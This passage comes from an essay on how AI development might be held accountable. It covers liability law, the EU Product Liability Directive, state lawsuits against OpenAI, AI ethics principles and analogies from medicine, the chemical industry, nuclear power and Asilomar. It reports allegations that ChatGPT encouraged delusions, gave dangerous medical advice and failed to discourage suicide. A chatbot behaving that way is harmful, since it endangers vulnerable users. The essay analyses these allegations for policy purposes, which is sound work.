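Strict liability is attractive in a field with vague principles because the court need not decide what careful AI development looks like. It gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm by whatever means work, though it does not enforce a code. The weakest part of the argument is how long "at first" lasts. AI has spread quickly since 2024, and once people depend on it, Choi's theory favours a more lenient rule. Wide use alone would not settle whether that rule applies, since he asks whether the services are vital or "merely profitable".

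Musser is more worried about ruinous liability. A flaw in a program exists in every copy, so a single mistake can injure millions of customers, and such risks are hard to insure. A federal commission proposed in 2020 to cap damages at 15% of a developer's annual revenue, apparently for each lawsuit. SolarWinds, whose software hackers compromised that year, had 425 of the 500 largest American companies as customers. If all of them had sued and won the maximum, SolarWinds could have owed 6,375% of its annual revenue.

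Musser would limit who may sue by having developers owe a duty only to customers under contract and a few others in a very similar position. Malpractice law usually treats financial losses this way, and Musser thinks the same reasoning applies to software, because customers cannot inspect the code and so cannot protect themselves when they sign the contract. The limit would also protect volunteers who give their code away.

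This rule is sensible for business software, where it is usually the customer who loses money. It fits AI less well, because many of the feared harms would fall on people who aren't customers. Suppose criminals use a chatbot to write an attack that shuts down a retailer's website. The retailer has no contract with the chatbot's developer, so under Musser's rule it could not recover its lost sales. Musser does not address problems specific to AI, but accepts that any limit meant to prevent ruinous liability will leave some victims without a remedy, and that even with such a limit a mass failure could bankrupt a developer.

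### Europe treats software as a product

The European Union has chosen product liability. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law that left unclear whether software counted as a product. The new rules cover software and AI systems, including cloud services, and apply to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was careful. It can also be liable for a bad update, or for failing to supply a security update while it still controls the software. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

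The directive makes cases easier to prove. An injured person can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, according to the European Parliament's summary. The court can also presume a defect or its effects if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. DataGuidance, a legal research service, notes that claimants can show this difficulty without explaining an AI system's particular characteristics. Compensation can cover medically recognised psychological injury, which matters for chatbots.

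Whether people can use these rights on time depends on where they live, because each member state must write the directive into its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, less than four months before the 9 December deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government still had not sent a bill to parliament.

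The directive has gaps. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Finland excludes this defence and Germany keeps it. The defence could matter for AI models, whose behaviour often surprises their developers. Purely financial loss is another gap. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money.

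The directive also gives voluntary codes no special standing. Reed Smith notes that compliance with mandatory safety requirements can affect whether a court finds a product defective. A company's own ethics principles are not mandatory, so they would matter mainly as evidence, for instance if internal records showed that the company had skipped a test it promised to run.

The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after incidents involving AI agents, including questions about who is responsible for harm during testing. Lawmakers disagree about reviving the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

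### American states sue over what OpenAI told its users

In the United States, state governments are using consumer-protection law against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The company also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms, and California sued separately in November over its testing.

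The states' approach avoids the question of whether AI developers are professionals. If a company tells customers that its product is safe, a court can compare that statement with what the company knew and did. Public promises that nobody could otherwise enforce may therefore gain some legal force, as the accountants' guidelines did. The suits also do not require an injured customer with the money and stamina to take on a large company.

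But a lawsuit over misleading statements can hold a company only to what it has said. Musser cites a similar case, in which federal regulators sued SolarWinds over its security. The court allowed claims that the company had described its practices misleadingly, but rejected the argument that existing law required particular security measures. A company that promised its customers nothing would have less to fear from such a suit, although it might find it harder to win customers.

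Private plaintiffs will have to prove that a chatbot caused the harm, which may be difficult. Someone who killed themselves after months of talking to a chatbot may have been seriously ill before they started. Stored conversations should help because they record what the chatbot wrote, but they do not show what the person would have done without it.

### Why liability suits small harms better than catastrophes

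The threat of a lawsuit can change how careful people are, although the evidence from medicine is mixed. Many American states have capped the damages patients can win. Musser cites a study which found that the cap in Texas made patients less safe without attracting more doctors. Musser also cites other research which found that caps stabilised the insurance market or brought more doctors to rural areas.

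Liability works best when there is an identifiable victim, a provable cause, and a defendant who can pay. Suppose an AI product injures 10,000 people a year and each loses $100,000, for a total of $1 billion. If half of the victims sue and win, the company pays $500 million a year, which gives it a strong reason to fix the product. Courts and insurers also learn something from each case about what goes wrong.

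Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $100 million, or 1% of the harm. A company that cared only about its own money would spend no more than that on prevention, even if courts worked perfectly. Raising the damages would make no difference, because the company would already be bankrupt. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

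Proof is also harder in a catastrophe. If terrorists made a weapon with an AI model's help, investigators might never learn which model the terrorists used, or whether they could have made the weapon without it. Some harms have no particular victim. If AI-generated fakes gradually made people distrust all news, no individual reader could show a court what they had lost.

Nobody can sue for damages, either, until they have been harmed. Missouri's licensing board could have disciplined the Hyatt engineers as soon as their faulty design went into the building. If an AI company skips a test for dangerous capabilities and nothing goes wrong, nobody has grounds to sue for damages, and the company has saved the cost of the test.

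## What did AI ethics take from bioethics, and what did it leave behind?

From about 2016, companies, governments and charities published dozens of sets of ethical principles for AI. These are meant to guide developers before a product hurts somebody, whereas a court can usually award damages only afterwards. Many of the sets borrowed from bioethics, the ethics of medicine and biological research.

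### From four principles to five

In 1979 the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published a textbook built around four principles. Beauchamp had worked on the Belmont Report, and three of the principles (respect for autonomy, beneficence and justice) closely follow the report's. The fourth, non-maleficence, means not harming people, which the report had treated as part of beneficence. The principles can conflict, as when a patient refuses a blood transfusion that would save their life. Doctors then have to work out what each principle requires in that case and weigh the principles against each other. Philosophers call this approach *principlism*.

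*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) proposed five principles for AI, the four from bioethics and a new one called *explicability*. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) explains the comparison behind this list. Floridi and Cowls collected 47 principles from six prominent documents and found that the four bioethical principles covered most of them. But all six documents also called for people to be able to understand how AI systems work and to hold someone responsible for the way they work. Explicability covers both.

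Floridi and Cowls chose bioethics because they think it resembles digital ethics more closely than any other branch of applied ethics. They admit that the translation is imperfect and that the AI ethics documents they compare often use similar words for different things. Their categories are broad enough to count privacy as part of non-maleficence and protecting the planet as part of beneficence, which makes agreement easier to find. In a hospital, autonomy protects the patient's decision from the doctor, while in these documents it mostly concerns how much people should let machines decide. Floridi and Cowls ask whether people are the patient or the doctor in this picture, and answer that it depends on who they are, because a small fraction of humanity builds the technology that changes everyone else's lives.

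Some critics think the original four principles are enough, because explicability matters only as a means of achieving them. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* replies that bioethical principles were always meant to sit between general moral norms and the practical demands of medicine, and that explicability can do the same for AI. Either way, half of explicability is accountability, which is not among medicine's four principles. A hospital patient who wants to know who is responsible can turn to medical boards and courts, but adding accountability to a list of principles does not create a body for AI developers to answer to.

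The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence took over all five principles in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) and credited Beauchamp and Childress. The draft stated that the guidelines were not legally binding, and promised a way for organisations to endorse them voluntarily. It also listed a right to opt out of AI decisions. A patient can sue a surgeon who operates without consent, but a job applicant whose CV an employer had screened with AI could not have used the guidelines to enforce the right to opt out. The final version of April 2019 dropped beneficence as a separate principle. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, it kept respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, and added seven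 requirements that were more detailed.

By then there were many other lists. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19, including Google, and government agencies 18. These were the most common principles:

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Among the four of bioethics? |
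|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | No |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Yes |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | Yes |
| Responsibility | 60 | No |
| Privacy | 47 | No |
| Beneficence | 41 | Yes |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Yes |

AI ethics only partly resembles bioethics. Autonomy, the basis of informed consent, appears in fewer than half of the documents. The most common principles instead include transparency and responsibility, which roughly correspond to the two halves of explicability.

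Jobin and colleagues found no principle common to all 84 documents they reviewed, and the same principle often had different requirements in different documents. Transparency could mean publishing source code, explaining how a company used data, or disclosing investments in AI. They also found that data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main proponents of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Unlike an audit, a technical solution doesn't require a company to let outsiders check for breaches.

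Floridi and Cowls worried that so many lists of AI principles would create a "market for principles", where organisations choose the ones they like. Lechterman warns that competing standards can reduce accountability, because an organisation can pick whichever burdens it least. By July 2021, one online repository held hundreds of proposals for AI ethics.

### What medicine had besides principles

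Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that principles worked in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks: common aims and fiduciary duties, a professional history, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

Doctors have a *fiduciary duty* to their patients, which is a legal duty to put the patients' interests first. Patient and doctor broadly want the same thing, even though they disagree about what health is. Hospitals have to watch their budgets, but Mittelstadt thinks strict regulation prevents them from sacrificing patients' health to do so. By contrast, when a company sells courts a program for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, the court may want quick decisions, the defendant wants a fair hearing, and the company's main duty is to its shareholders. When the parties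 don't share an aim, deciding what is ethical becomes a contest between their interests.

Medicine's long history as a profession gives doctors a detailed idea of what a good doctor does. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, was mainly about professional conduct and a paternalistic duty to help patients. Later versions gave more weight to patients' choices, and the code now covers many specific practices and technologies. AI developers come from many disciplines with different traditions, and the codes of the ACM and the IEEE are short and theoretical by comparison. Developers also find it harder to learn from experience than doctors, who often see whether a treatment has hurt a patient. Someone who chose the training data for a lending program may never hear about the people it wrongly turned down.

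Medicine also has methods for turning principles into decisions. Ethics committees discuss hard cases, hospitals write policies, and doctors can look to precedents, so doctors rarely need to argue from the principle of beneficence itself. Techniques exist for building values into software, but Mittelstadt notes that researchers have mostly tried them in universities. They also take time and money, which companies may not want to spend. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) describes interviews at three Finnish healthcare startups, where one might expect unusual attention to ethics. The developers recognised transparency as a goal but did not formally pursue it, and had no plans for dealing with unexpected behaviour by their systems.

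Fairness, for example, can be hard to translate into practice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk far more often than white ones. The company behind it replied that a given score meant about the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Both claims can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 200 of the 1,000 in another. A program labels 500 people in the first group high-risk, of whom 300 reoffend, and 200 in the second, of whom 120 reoffend. The label indicates the same risk in both groups, because 60% of the people who receive it reoffend. But the program wrongly labels 40% of the people in the first group who would not have reoffended (200 of 500), compared with 10% in the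 second (80 of 800).

When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect prediction program generally cannot give its label the same meaning for every group and also keep all its error rates equal across them. A developer told to "be fair" must therefore choose between these definitions of fairness, and the principle does not specify which one to use. Mittelstadt concludes that agreement on a word like "fairness" can hide a political disagreement that appears only when somebody has to build something.

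The last difference is legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor can lose their licence or face a malpractice suit, while a developer expelled from the ACM can carry on working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of research on professional behaviour, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical conduct. Codes had an effect only when organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. Signing a code with no enforceable duties can immediately improve a developer's reputation without obliging it to do anything.

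Only one of Mittelstadt's four differences, legal and professional accountability, is directly about enforcement, so his argument is broader than the claim that AI ethics lacks penalties. But the differences overlap. Courts and medical boards help enforce a doctor's fiduciary duty, and an ethics committee that works out what a principle requires may also be able to stop a study. A new enforcement institution could therefore supply some of the other things AI development lacks. American courts did this in medicine when they defined the standard of care in more detail.

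Medicine's record also suggests that common aims and a long history are not enough. American doctors had both when they carried out the unethical studies that Beecher described in 1966. Researchers arguably had a second aim, new knowledge, which sometimes conflicted with the patient's interests. That supports Mittelstadt's point about aims, but it also means that medicine needed outside enforcement where its aims diverged, and in commercial AI they diverge most of the time.

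Mittelstadt's proposals include licensing developers of high-risk systems, such as police facial recognition, and focusing more on the ethics of businesses than on the conduct of individual employees. Corrêa and colleagues also want both the profession and the industry to be regulated. Since 2019, companies, conferences and universities have tried several less drastic substitutes, which differ in what they had the power to block.

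### Google's pledge and its nine-day council

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The company promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, and it let the Maven contract lapse. That October it also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it may not have given up much, but the pledge still seems to have influenced at least one expensive decision.

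On 26 March 2019 Google announced an external council to advise it on applying the principles. The eight members included Luciano Floridi, whose team had proposed explicability, and they were due to meet four times that year. The council could not veto a product or a contract. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had held a single meeting.

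Google's employees had more influence than its advisers in both episodes, because the company needed their work and could not replace thousands of them quickly. Mittelstadt saw some hope in such protests, but noted that employees who put the public before their company often suffer serious personal consequences. Staff pressure also depends on the labour market and on which issues employees care about. An advisory council with no powers, chosen by the company it advises, has even less leverage.

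In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but did not rule out any type of product.

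The change shows what happens when nobody outside a company controls who may change a rule. The pledge lasted for more than six years, during which military AI became more valuable and Google's competitors took on defence work. In the model of self-interested compliance, the gain from breaking the norm rose. Google could rewrite the pledge instead of breaking it, without asking a regulator, a court or the people it was meant to protect. A promise offers little protection if the company that made it can withdraw it when keeping it is no longer in the company's interest. This is true even if the new policy is better, as some people think it is because democratic governments need good technology to defend themselves.

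### Review by a conference and by a funder

A paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, can help a young researcher get a job, so the organisers could set conditions for considering submissions. In 2020 they required every submission to include a statement of the work's broader impact, including possible harm to society. Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review.

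The conference received more than 9,400 submissions that year. According to its organisers, thirteen went to ethics reviewers, seven were accepted on condition that the authors made changes, and four, or about one in 2,400 submissions, were rejected on ethical grounds. The rate may be low because few papers were harmful, or because reviewers trained in mathematics and programming did not notice the ones that were. The statements may also have discouraged some authors from submitting, but no one can count the papers they withheld.

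Even a rejection came after the researchers had done the work, and they could still post the paper online or submit it elsewhere. In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist that included questions about harm, and described ethics review as educational rather than prohibitive. A conference can enforce rules about what its authors disclose, as medical journals did with trial registration, but it has little power over what a company builds.

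Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review intervenes earlier. It covers risks that the university's institutional review board cannot, because federal rules tell such boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A board can ask whether a facial recognition study might harm volunteers who pose for photographs, but not whether the police might later misuse the software. Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme must describe their project's risks to society and explain how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines comments and can ask for changes, and the researchers receive no money until the process is complete.

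Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who set up the scheme, evaluated its first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. All the researchers who answered their survey were willing to submit projects again, and 58% felt the review had influenced their research design. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be between 37% and 77%. The respondents were also judging a process that controlled their funding, and the evaluation could not show whether the changes they made would prevent harm.

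Still, the Stanford scheme relies on control over funding, as the Public Health Service did in 1966, and applies it before the work begins. It also covers harm to people outside the study, where much of the risk from AI lies. Its main limit is that researchers with other funding can avoid it, and companies that pay for their own research never have to apply.

### Researchers who have no ethics board

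The lack of ethics review can also hinder people who want to act responsibly. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants, such as experiments on whether chatbots make people emotionally dependent. They report that the absence of formal ethics review in industry and non-profits impedes such research, particularly when it is high-risk. One interviewee, a policy manager at a non-profit, worked around this by funding student fellowships at universities, which have review boards.

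This finding is based on three interviewees, and the survey suggests that ethics compliance is not a leading obstacle for most researchers. Respondents rated its impact at 1 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of funding. But about 71% of respondents worked in academia, where review boards are common, so the survey is weak evidence of how often researchers elsewhere lack one. Another interviewee complained about delays from ethics approval, much as social scientists have since the 1960s.

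Even so, the three interviews suggest that without review boards there may be less research on the harms of AI, and the people doing it may be less concerned about harm. A board can refuse a study, but it can also give a careful researcher permission to go ahead and an independent opinion on the risks. Where no board exists, a conscientious organisation may drop a useful study of how AI affects people, while a less conscientious one runs it anyway, as Facebook did with its users' feeds.

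### What principles can still do

Elizabeth Seger makes the strongest reply to Mittelstadt. She accepts that principles alone cannot govern AI but thinks critics have overlooked part of what they do. Principles give people a starting point for writing more specific rules, and they shape a profession's culture. Repeating "do no harm" affects which problems medical students notice and what they would be ashamed to do, even though it does not tell them which drug to prescribe.

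Seger compares two doctors who must both obtain informed consent. One believes in patients' autonomy and makes sure that they understand their options. The other thinks the doctor knows best and does the minimum the rule requires. No inspector can check every conversation, so the rule works better if doctors believe in its purpose. Similarly, developers who see a safety test as pointless paperwork may look for the quickest way to pass it. In the model of self-interested compliance, shared principles make people feel worse about breaking a rule, which matters most when they are unlikely to be caught.

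Seger's account fits the history of medicine, where respect for patients' choices gradually replaced paternalism. But courts, funders and review boards were pushing in the same direction, so it is hard to tell how much the principles achieved by themselves. The early evidence from software is discouraging. In McNamara's experiment, reading the ACM's code of ethics made no observable difference to developers' decisions. That experiment measured the effect of showing people a code, but a professional culture may take decades to form. Google's employees did protest when they thought their company was betraying its values, which is roughly what Seger would hope for.

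There is better evidence that principles can be a starting point for rules. The preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024, a binding law, refers to the expert group's 2019 guidelines. Several of the group's requirements, including human oversight, transparency and technical robustness, correspond to the act's duties for high-risk systems. The guidelines may have made the law easier to write by giving legislators a shared vocabulary, but legislators took five years to turn them into duties and attach fines. Principles can also delay rules, and the same document may help at one time and delay at another. Mittelstadt warns that companies' voluntary commitments give policymakers a reason not to regulate.

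Lechterman points out that accountability cannot supply its own standards, so enforcement alone won't solve the problem. Officials who faithfully carry out the orders of a genocidal regime are highly accountable to their superiors. In AI, people still disagree about basic questions, such as whether a program must help correct existing inequalities or only avoid making them worse. An auditor could check whether a program like COMPAS has equal error rates across groups, or whether its scores mean the same thing for every group, but the audit would not settle which kind of fairness a court should want.

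This is a good reason not to tell an AI regulator to enforce a list of 84 documents, but a weaker reason to wait for agreement before enforcing anything. Making developers keep records and explain their decisions can expose obvious wrongs and, as Lechterman notes, help everyone else work out better standards. Medicine took a similar approach in 1966, when the Public Health Service required committee review and left the committees to argue about what the principles meant.

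## Is enforcement really what makes the difference?

The 1966 grant rule and the journals' condition on trial registration are good evidence that a penalty can make people follow a norm they had been neglecting. But both come from medicine and concern duties that are easy to check. If enforcement gives principles their force in general, then codes without enforcement should do little in other fields, and adding it should help. Researchers have tested this on employees and on chemical plants, with mixed results. A famous case from 1974 also seems to contradict this idea. Biologists paused some of their own genetic experiments and kept to the pause although no law required it.

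### What a code does to one person's decisions

The experiment on the ACM's code of ethics tested its text without any enforcement. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and told the rest that it rested on the ACM's code, showing them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, most based on dilemmas that programmers had described online, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

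Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an official emissions test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to write software that evaded a test, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

Even if the code had lowered that share by ten percentage points, the researchers would probably have missed it with groups this small. In some scenarios the code could hardly have helped, because nearly everyone chose the cautious option anyway. For example, only one of the 63 students said they would copy sensitive work data to a personal drive. The participants also reported what they would do at an imaginary company, after reading the code once. Most importantly, neither group faced any penalty. The experiment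 is some evidence that reading a code does little by itself, but it can't show that enforcing the code would have done more.

Unexpectedly, none of the nineteen students who recognised the real scandal behind the Volkswagen scenario was willing to write the software. They may have remembered the consequences of the deception for Volkswagen, though students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

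Researchers have to study real workplaces to compare having a code with enforcing one. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010), the meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites, combined more than thirty years of such research. It found that codes matter only when enforced, after taking other features of the workplace into account. It also found that several factors predicted people's behavior better than they predicted people's stated intentions, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on questionnaires like the one about the ACM's code.

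Schell-Busey's 2009 dissertation, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, also pooled earlier studies but reached a more favourable conclusion about codes, finding that codes, enforcement and support from top managers all had significant positive effects. The two results may be compatible. Schell-Busey estimated the effect of each element separately, and companies that have a code are more likely to enforce one, so some of the apparent benefit of codes may come from enforcement.

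Even the finding about enforcement is tentative. *Good apples in good barrels*, a later study of the same question, notes that it rests on a limited number of studies. Where those studies are surveys, employees who report that their company enforces its code may simply work for a well-run company. The later study also found that conscientious people responded more strongly to enforcement than others. If people complied out of self-interest, one would expect penalties to matter most to those who care least about the rules. Enforcement may therefore work partly by showing dutiful employees that the company takes its code seriously.

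### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public did not distinguish much between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

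*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how weakly these codes were enforced. A company had to work on reducing its waste, but it set its own target, could make progress by using less office paper, and assessed its own performance. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law, which had ended the engineers' ban on competitive bidding, also limited the penalties the association could impose.

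King and Lenox could check the results because American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government. They used data on 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 and gave more weight to more poisonous substances. They estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and products, then checked whether it emitted more or less than expected.

Companies that were dirtier than others in the same line of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, but this finding is uncertain. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, and members may have reported their emissions more honestly. Still, King and Lenox found no sign that the programme had made its members improve faster. The industry's total emissions, weighted by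 toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large improvement that had nothing to do with the programme.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, later tried to separate the effect of the programme from the kind of company that joined it. Among other things, they used whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, since such a company had not joined for the sake of the programme. They estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the industry, so the members' plants were nearly four years behind. One possible reason is that membership reassured outsiders, who then put less pressure on the company, as the theory of decoupling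 would predict.

The same two economists also found evidence that enforcement may not be essential. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by 69.3% between 1988 and 2001, when it still had no compulsory outside checks. With a different statistical method, the estimated reduction was less than a quarter as large, but it still avoided losses of $180 million a year.

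A code without penalties may therefore have made plants safer without making the air around them any cleaner. The most likely explanation is that an explosion can kill a company's own workers and close its plant, whereas the neighbours bear much of the harm from routine pollution. The programme's workshops helped companies learn from one another, and a manager who learned how to prevent explosions had good reason to do so. So the fall in accidents shows that a code can spread useful advice, but it is weak evidence that a code can make companies do what they otherwise wouldn't.

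### Adding inspectors to the chemical code

From 2005 the association required its members to have independent auditors certify that they were following the programme. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that this had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents either. If the lack of inspection had been the main problem, the members' plants should have improved relative to others once certification began.

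These results count against the idea that a code needs only inspectors. However, the auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its environmental and safety goals, and a company could pass without meeting any particular limit on emissions. By then American law also covered most of what the programme had originally asked for, so certification had less to add. Of the six jobs of enforcement, the association had hired somebody to look for breaches, but it had not made the duties much more specific or the penalties much more likely.

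King's broader view, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, is that the more effective industry programmes have clear and impartial checks and also discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. By that account, Responsible Care acquired the checks but still lacked enough outside pressure, while the American nuclear industry had both.

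### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. INPO's inspectors include experienced staff from other plants, who know where problems are likely to be hidden. The chair of the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

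The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does not punish companies directly. It reports its findings privately to a company's chief executive, whose rivals and colleagues run the other plants. INPO's board consists of senior executives from the member companies, so it is less independent of the industry than a court is. But a company that ignores its advice has at least two other organisations to worry about.

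According to Camacho, insurance companies use INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Devanney, who writes a blog critical of nuclear regulation, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also requires all the other operators to contribute if the damage from a major accident exceeds the insurance of the plant where it happened. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care whether the others are careful. However, Earth Track, a group critical of energy subsidies, considers the theory that this leads to more self-policing "far from proven".

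The other is the NRC, which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed an assessment to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, called the regulator the "gorilla in the closet". At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, Rees writes, managers resisted INPO's criticism for years. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty, and INPO then pressed the company's board to replace its leaders. The company made serious changes only after the shutdown.

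People in the industry often give a different explanation. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), a utility's chairman says the key to INPO is the involvement of chief executives, and the article plays down federal authority and costly penalties. Chief executives' involvement surely matters, but they may be so involved because they know that a regulator can shut their plants and that one bad accident could ruin all of them.

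American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s, and the country has not had another accident on that scale. How much of this is due to INPO is unclear, because every operator joined, leaving no comparison group. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, also credits the utilities' safety culture, a strong independent regulator and better rules based on risk. Reliability is also profitable. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so part of INPO's success may resemble the fall in chemical accidents.

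After the 2010 oil spill, the US National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill held up INPO as a model for offshore drilling, but it did not expect the industry to police itself alone. The commission's *Safety is not proprietary* called for more effective government oversight along with a transformation of the industry's safety culture.

### A pause that biologists kept without a law

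By the early 1970s biologists had learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned an experiment that might have put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a type of bacteria found in the human gut. He put the plan aside after other scientists objected. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

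Nobody had the legal power to impose this pause, yet as far as anyone knows, researchers kept to it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would have to wait. In June 1976 the NIH issued detailed guidelines, and scientists who broke them could lose their grants.

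For those first months, the biologists followed a norm without a licensing board, an inspector or a fine. This is a counterexample to the claim that principles need formal enforcement, but the biologists had several substitutes for it.

Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people who asked for the pause included leaders of the field, such as Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed one of its main methods. A small group of scientists reviewed one another's papers and grant applications. A breach would have been hard to hide, because academic biologists gain little from experiments they don't publish. In the model of self-interested compliance, a breach carried no formal penalty, but the chance of detection was high and the damage to a scientist's reputation could have been severe.

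Most American researchers also depended on the NIH for funding, and the scientists who called for the pause had asked the NIH to write guidelines. Anyone who ignored the pause risked annoying the agency that would soon make the rules. At Asilomar, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be sued if an experiment made someone ill, and several participants later remembered this as a turning point.

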